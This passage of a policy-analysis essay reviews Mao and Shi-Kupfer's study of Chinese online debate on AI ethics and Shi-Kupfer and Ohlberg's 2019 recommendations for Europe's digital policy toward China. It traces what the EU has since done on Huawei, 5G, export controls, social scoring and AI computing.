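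Few writers were simply enthusiastic. On WeChat 7.1 per cent of articles judged AI to be mainly beneficial, 27.1 per cent stressed its risks and 37.7 per cent saw both sides. Zhihu users were more divided, with 19.4 per cent positive and 38.7 per cent worried. The commonest hope on both platforms was for social benefits such as better medical care and less tedious work. Zhihu users were also much more likely to expect people and AI to complement each other (11.3 per cent, against 2 per cent on WeChat). Their concerns differed too:

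| Concern | WeChat (%) | Zhihu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and liability | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| Privacy | 16.5 | 2.9 |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Future of humanity | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Inequality | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Jobs | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Human autonomy | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Systems nobody can explain | 5.6 | 2.3 |

The Zhihu figure for the future of humanity is doubtful, because Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe the topic as a particular emphasis on Zhihu but give a higher share to jobs, which they rank second.

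On WeChat, 63.5 per cent of the articles recommended something, most often laws and standards (31.2 per cent of recommendations). Only 14.2 per cent of Zhihu posts did so, and the most common advice was to adapt and keep learning (28.3 per cent). Mao and Shi-Kupfer connect this advice with Chinese philosophical traditions. But 14.2 per cent of the 372 Zhihu posts is 53 posts, and the percentages for each kind of advice are consistent with 53 recommendations in total. The most common advice would then come from about fifteen people, too few to support a conclusion about culture.

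The method has other weaknesses. Mao and Shi-Kupfer relied on the search engines Sogou and Baidu, and acknowledge that they can't tell how the algorithms shaped the results. They could only find posts that had survived the censors, some of them for six years. They both coded a trial sample of 20 items from each platform and agreed on the results, but after that one of them appears to have coded WeChat and the other Zhihu. If so, some of the difference between the platforms may come from the coders.

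People could evidently discuss privacy at length as long as they blamed a company, a foreigner or technology in general. When WeChat authors wrote about biased AI, most of their cases came from abroad, such as an Amazon recruiting program that favoured men. The only Chinese cases were commercial platforms that charged customers different prices. One sociologist complained that old people couldn't use the Covid health code, and that a family had to hold a 94-year-old woman up to a bank's facial recognition camera. None of the examples that Mao and Shi-Kupfer report concerns the police or Xinjiang.

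Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2020), in *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, reached a gloomier conclusion from a much larger sample. They compared 140,000 articles about AI published from 2015 to 2018 on WeChat and *People's Daily Online*, the website of the party's main newspaper. They had expected WeChat to challenge the official view, but found that its coverage was similar. Companies and government agencies dominated the discussion on both platforms and wrote mainly about AI's economic potential, with little critical debate.

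Both findings can be right. Zeng and colleagues looked at articles about AI in general, so they could judge how common criticism was. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "ethics", a word that people with concerns tend to use, so they could show how varied the criticism was but not how much of it an ordinary user would see. A few hundred critical articles would hardly show up among 140,000. Unlike King and colleagues, neither team recorded posts before they were deleted, so neither could measure what the censors removed.

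Answering C.H. Beck's question about democratisation also requires evidence that public criticism changes what the authorities do. Mao and Shi-Kupfer offer the case of Megvii, a Chinese AI start-up. A demonstration video of its system for monitoring pupils' faces and emotions drew wide criticism on Weibo. In their account, the Ministry of Education then issued guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools. They date the video to 2018, but press coverage of the uproar seems to come from early September 2019, after the ministry signed the guidance in August. The criticism is therefore more likely to explain the ministry's public promise to restrict facial recognition than the guidance.

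They also link the concerns in their sample to the crackdown on technology companies and the data protection law of August 2021, though they concede that these measures did not limit the government's own use of AI. Ant's risky loans and Jack Ma's speech are enough to explain much of the crackdown without the concerns raised on Zhihu.

Social credit is a better example. Chinese lawyers objected that officials were stretching "credit" to cover behaviour such as eating on the underground, and that blacklists restricted citizens' rights without justification. The limits of 2019 and 2025 address part of that criticism. Table.Media's *Some things can also be found in a very similar form* (2024), an interview with the legal scholar Marianne von Blomberg, describes the Chinese debate as more critical than many in the West realise. But the lawyers were experts, and their complaints about overzealous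 local officials suited a central government that wanted uniform rules anyway. They obtained better administration, but this gave citizens no power to choose who governs them.

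## What does Shi-Kupfer ask of Europe, and what has Europe done?

C.H. Beck's description of Shi-Kupfer's book includes no advice to European governments, and no known interview or review includes the book's advice either. Her fullest known advice is in *China's Digital Rise*, the 2019 report she wrote with Mareike Ohlberg, but she may have changed her mind in the four years between the report and the book.

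The report grew out of a foresight paper that the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, commissioned in autumn 2018. On 2 October MERICS held a workshop on how China would affect Europe's digital environment by 2030, with guests from the German defence ministry, the industry association Bitkom and the security firm G DATA, among others. By the time Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg published the report in April 2019, the Commission had called China a "systemic rival" and recommended a common approach to the security of 5G mobile networks. Much of their advice is for more coordination in Brussels, which is unsurprising given that the Commission's think tank commissioned the original paper.

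### Four dangers

The first danger was economic dependence. Chinese firms had a protected home market and state support, so they could undercut European competitors. Customers without an affordable alternative might then become locked in. Alibaba was planning a logistics hub in Liège and recruiting governments for its own cross-border trading platform, which Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought might undermine the EU's digital single market. They also saw benefits, since Chinese services could offer an alternative to the dominant American ones and Huawei had at least 23 research centres in Europe by 2018.

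They were more worried about critical infrastructure, meaning phone networks and "smart cities", where sensors and software help run traffic, waste collection and policing. Huawei had signed agreements with Duisburg and Malta, and was installing video surveillance for the Serbian interior ministry in Belgrade. In China, such systems both improve public services and extend surveillance. European governments had asked "very few questions" about this. Duisburg let its agreement lapse in 2022.

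The evidence on cyberattacks was thinner. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, knew of 23 attacks from China on European targets since 2005, all espionage and most against government institutions. Companies rarely report break-ins, so the true number was surely higher. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also feared badly secured household devices. They cited a forecast that the world would have 200 billion connected devices by 2020, 95 per cent of them made in China, but that total was about ten times too high.

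The last danger was that China's social credit system would also cover Europeans. Foreign companies in China already had files, and Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg expected long-term foreign residents to get them too. They warned that the authorities could use these records to make foreign firms obey Chinese censorship. China's aviation authority had already tried this in April 2018, when it told 36 foreign airlines to stop listing Taiwan as a separate country and threatened to enter refusals in the industry's credit records. Lufthansa and British Airways changed their websites.

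### Four possible futures

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg built their scenarios from two questions: whether China would be cooperative or assertive, and whether Europe would be united or divided.

| | China cooperative | China assertive |
|---|---|---|
| **Europe united** | Europe safeguards its interests (best case) | Europe's response drives confrontation |
| **Europe divided** | Chinese firms expand in Europe without a political response | China and the United States leave Europe behind (worst case) |

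The best-case scenario required Beijing to stop its massive support for favoured companies and to protect intellectual property. Beijing seemed more likely to do this while Chinese firms still needed foreign components and research partners. American export controls have since given Beijing a strong reason to end that dependence.

The answer to one question affects the answer to the other. In the confrontation scenario, Europe protects its networks and China responds with more subsidies and more espionage, so European unity helps produce the Chinese assertiveness that the table treats as a separate condition. European unity could therefore prevent the best case. The two questions also leave out the United States, although Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote that Europe's success depended partly on relations with Washington.

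### Huawei and 5G

By 2019, Huawei had supplied equipment for more of Europe's 180 5G trials than any other manufacturer. China had 14.1 network sites per 10,000 people, compared with 8.7 in Germany and 4.7 in the United States, and planned to spend 411 billion dollars on 5G by 2030. Chinese experts had submitted 40 per cent of the proposed standards to 3GPP, the international body that writes the technical rules for mobile networks, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the proposals were important. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg cited a forecast that China would have 576 million 5G users by 2025, but it had already passed a billion in 2024.

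European intelligence agencies had little proof of wrongdoing by Huawei, but they worried that they could not reliably detect or rule out illegitimate data flows. Huawei cited law firms to show that Chinese law did not oblige it to help with intelligence work, but many experts thought it could hardly refuse a request from Beijing. Britain had inspected Huawei's code for years, and the inspectors' 2018 report raised new doubts. This is a good argument against relying on inspection alone, even if no one finds a hidden back door.

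Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wanted governments to assess the risks together, share information about Chinese firms in critical infrastructure, and agree on a position before Europe split, but they did not demand a ban.

In January 2020 the EU agreed on a voluntary "toolbox" of measures. It advised governments to restrict high-risk suppliers, meaning vendors that European authorities consider a security risk in critical networks because of their ties to a foreign state. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 member states had restricted or excluded such suppliers, and the Commission complained publicly, naming Huawei and ZTE. Sweden had banned both in 2020, but Spain gave Huawei contracts in 2025 to store recordings of court-ordered wiretaps.

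Germany moved slowly. A 2021 law allowed the government to prohibit components, but Chinese suppliers provided 59 per cent of the country's 5G radio equipment in 2022, according to the consultancy Strand Consult. In July 2024 the network operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese software that manages the antennas, but may keep the antennas. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany would allow no Chinese components in 6G. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring mobile networks across the EU to remove high-risk suppliers within three years of those suppliers being named. This is the common position Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had wanted seven years earlier, though it goes further than they did.

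Cost was one reason for the delay. In 2019 the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, estimated that excluding Chinese vendors would add 55 billion euros to the cost of European 5G and delay its rollout by 18 months. Strand Consult put the cost of replacing the equipment at 3.5 billion dollars. The GSMA counted the higher prices that operators would pay with fewer competitors, while Strand Consult argued that much of the old equipment needed replacing anyway. Neither estimate includes losses from Chinese retaliation. After the Swedish ban, Sweden's Ericsson saw its share of the main 5G contract from China Mobile, China's largest operator, fall from about 11 per cent to 2 per cent.

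Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg acknowledged that Europe had no alternatives to Huawei at similar prices. But Europe did have Ericsson and Nokia, two of the world's leading suppliers of mobile network equipment, so mobile networks are one of the easier areas in which to follow their advice.

### Money, chips and American firms

Shi-Kupfer's first recommendation is a "strategically autonomous" digital policy, with new sources of finance, joint research and common standards. In AI, Europe's most visible response is a plan for large computing centres. Xinhua reported in November 2026, after EU leaders had discussed AI in Dublin, that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen planned seven of these "gigafactories" for about 30 billion euros. She also said Europe needed at least 500 billion euros for technological sovereignty as a whole.

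These centres will need advanced processors, which Europe mostly buys from the American company Nvidia. Europe depends just as heavily on American firms for cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European market in 2025 and European providers about 15 per cent. Removing Chinese suppliers does not reduce this dependence, and can increase it if American firms replace them. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg recognised the problem, describing a worst case in which Europe depends on products from China "or the United States, for that matter". Yet they also recommended closer alignment with Washington, because Europe and the United States shared democratic systems and values. That was reasonable in 2019, even with Donald Trump in office, but it does not address what Europe should do when an ally uses its dependence as leverage.

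The opposite objection concerns cheap open-weight models from China. A European company can run one on its own servers without sending any data to China, and it becomes less dependent on American providers. When Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, the downloadable models remained available. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote before such models were available. They generally recommended welcoming attractive Chinese products as alternatives, but examining subsidies, security and lock-in first. For downloadable models, security and lock-in are the more useful tests, since a company can check a model's behaviour before using it and design its own systems so that switching to another model is easy.

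### The rest of the list

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wanted the EU to put conditions on Chinese investors' access to its digital market, so that Europe could demand the same access in China. The EU has since acquired tools for doing this, and in June 2025 it used one to exclude Chinese companies from large public contracts for medical devices. China imposed a similar exclusion on European companies within weeks.

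Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg asked for tighter export controls so that European firms would not help build China's surveillance state. Amnesty International found in 2020 that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to Chinese customers, including police. In 2021, the EU began requiring export licences for surveillance technology not on its control list if the exporter knows, or the authorities warn, that the buyer may use it for repression. The EU also adopted the sanctions against hackers that Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg recommended. The first targets, in July 2020, included two Chinese citizens and a company in Tianjin.

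Another recommendation was to look for China's weaknesses in changes to official plans and in the online debates of Chinese experts. Shi-Kupfer later did part of this work in the China Spektrum project. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal party, funded the project in 2022 and 2023. Europe's best-known advantage is in chipmaking. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept these machines from China since 2019, but it did so under American pressure and not as part of a European plan. The task force that Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg proposed to coordinate China policy between the Commission and member states seems never to have been set up.

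They advised Europe to protest to Beijing when Chinese rules threatened Europeans' privacy and to watch for forced transfers of data. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok 530 million euros, mainly because the company had not shown that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it. They also wanted talks on an EU-China investment agreement to prioritize digital questions. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2020, but the European Parliament froze it in May 2021 after China sanctioned several of its members.

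Shi-Kupfer also asked Europe to set common rules with democracies such as Japan and South Korea, work on international law in cyberspace, and offer an alternative to the "Digital Silk Road", China's programme of building networks abroad. The EU announced that alternative, Global Gateway, in 2021, with a target of 300 billion euros.

Europe has done the most in making rules, an area where Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wanted it to lead the world. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. It applies to companies as well as authorities, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the ban would not cover much of China's actual system,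 because most of that system concerns companies, and a court can keep a blacklist of debtors without AI.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also foresaw that critics would compare social credit with German credit ratings and Dutch checks for welfare fraud, and replied that the Chinese pilots went far beyond anything European law would allow. European courts have since limited both practices. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible fraud. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a score from Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, which brings it under strict data protection rules.

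### Cooperation with conditions

In 2019 Shi-Kupfer still thought that China's technological rise need not be a threat if cooperation was open and reciprocal. She and Ohlberg wanted Europe to work with China on industrial AI and device standards, with "red lines" and exit options for joint research. In 2020 she, Rebecca Arcesati and others published a report on industrial platforms, the online services that connect machines, factories and suppliers. Its subtitle referred to "challenges and opportunities" for German companies.

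Shi-Kupfer and Soffel (2021) take a sharper tone in *Soft Power und harte Fakten*, an article for the magazine *Internationale Politik* that the University of Trier lists as "Das Ende der Naivität" ("The end of naivety"). She and Christian Soffel, a fellow sinologist at Trier, begin with a children's book in which a schoolboy says the coronavirus came from China. After protests from a Chinese consulate, anonymous Chinese voices in the state press and German critics of racism, the publisher apologised and destroyed the remaining copies. Shi-Kupfer and Soffel conclude that the greatest challenge China poses to liberal societies is those societies' own lack of backbone. They want Europeans to drop the "mantra" that "we must cooperate with China" and to test every joint project against European interests and values.

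This is a real change of emphasis, though the idea of red lines was already there. China's sanctions of March 2021 help to explain it. They targeted MERICS, where Shi-Kupfer was still a fellow, and Adrian Zenz, a German researcher whom the article defends. Some of the difference also comes from the format, a magazine essay instead of a report for officials. The two still called China's digital tracing of Covid infections partly impressive and worth studying, provided Europeans also listened to the Chinese people who complained about faulty QR codes and poor data protection.

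One objection is that suspicion will also end useful cooperation. In *More Exchange At Eye-Level*, Ahlers and Heberer call for more research exchange with China. In *Die Debatte über Deutschlands Umgang mit China*, Pils and Weber mention German universities that stopped accepting holders of scholarships from the China Scholarship Council, a body under the Chinese education ministry. Recipients must pledge loyalty to the state, but a ban also shuts out students who signed only because they needed the money.

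Shi-Kupfer and Soffel reply that only Europeans who are prepared to break with official China can support the Chinese who want open cooperation. They mention Jia Qingguo, a political scientist who had publicly criticised the growing restrictions on Chinese scholars' foreign contacts. Their argument works well for institutions. They advise universities to separate themselves from the Confucius Institutes, China's state-backed language and culture centres, and in a later position paper Soffel and Shi-Kupfer (2023) trace the institutes' lines of command to the party-state. The argument works less well for individual students and researchers, who are often the people Shi-Kupfer wants to reach. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) looked for a middle way in *Academic cooperation with China* (2024), which recommends that universities take "a realistic approach".

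### Between confrontation and the worst case

In trade, Europe is now closest to the scenario in which its own response drives confrontation. Europe and China followed that pattern almost exactly when they imposed exclusions on each other over medical devices, and again in the dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. In September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important company decisions. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

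Europe is less united than this scenario assumes. Messingschlager, writing in the journal *Internationale Politik und Gesellschaft*, says years of separate national dealings with Beijing have produced a patchwork. In October 2024, ten EU governments voted for tariffs on Chinese electric cars, five voted against, including Germany, and twelve abstained. The tariffs still took effect because opponents needed a large majority to block them. EU procedure can sometimes make up for a lack of agreement on trade, where the EU has the power to act, but it couldn't do so on Huawei because national governments decide on the security of their own networks.

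In AI, Europe looks more like the worst case. The strongest models come from the United States and China, and European companies mostly choose between them. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg expected that Europe in this position would also depend on foreign suppliers for its critical infrastructure, but it still has two suppliers of its own in mobile networks.
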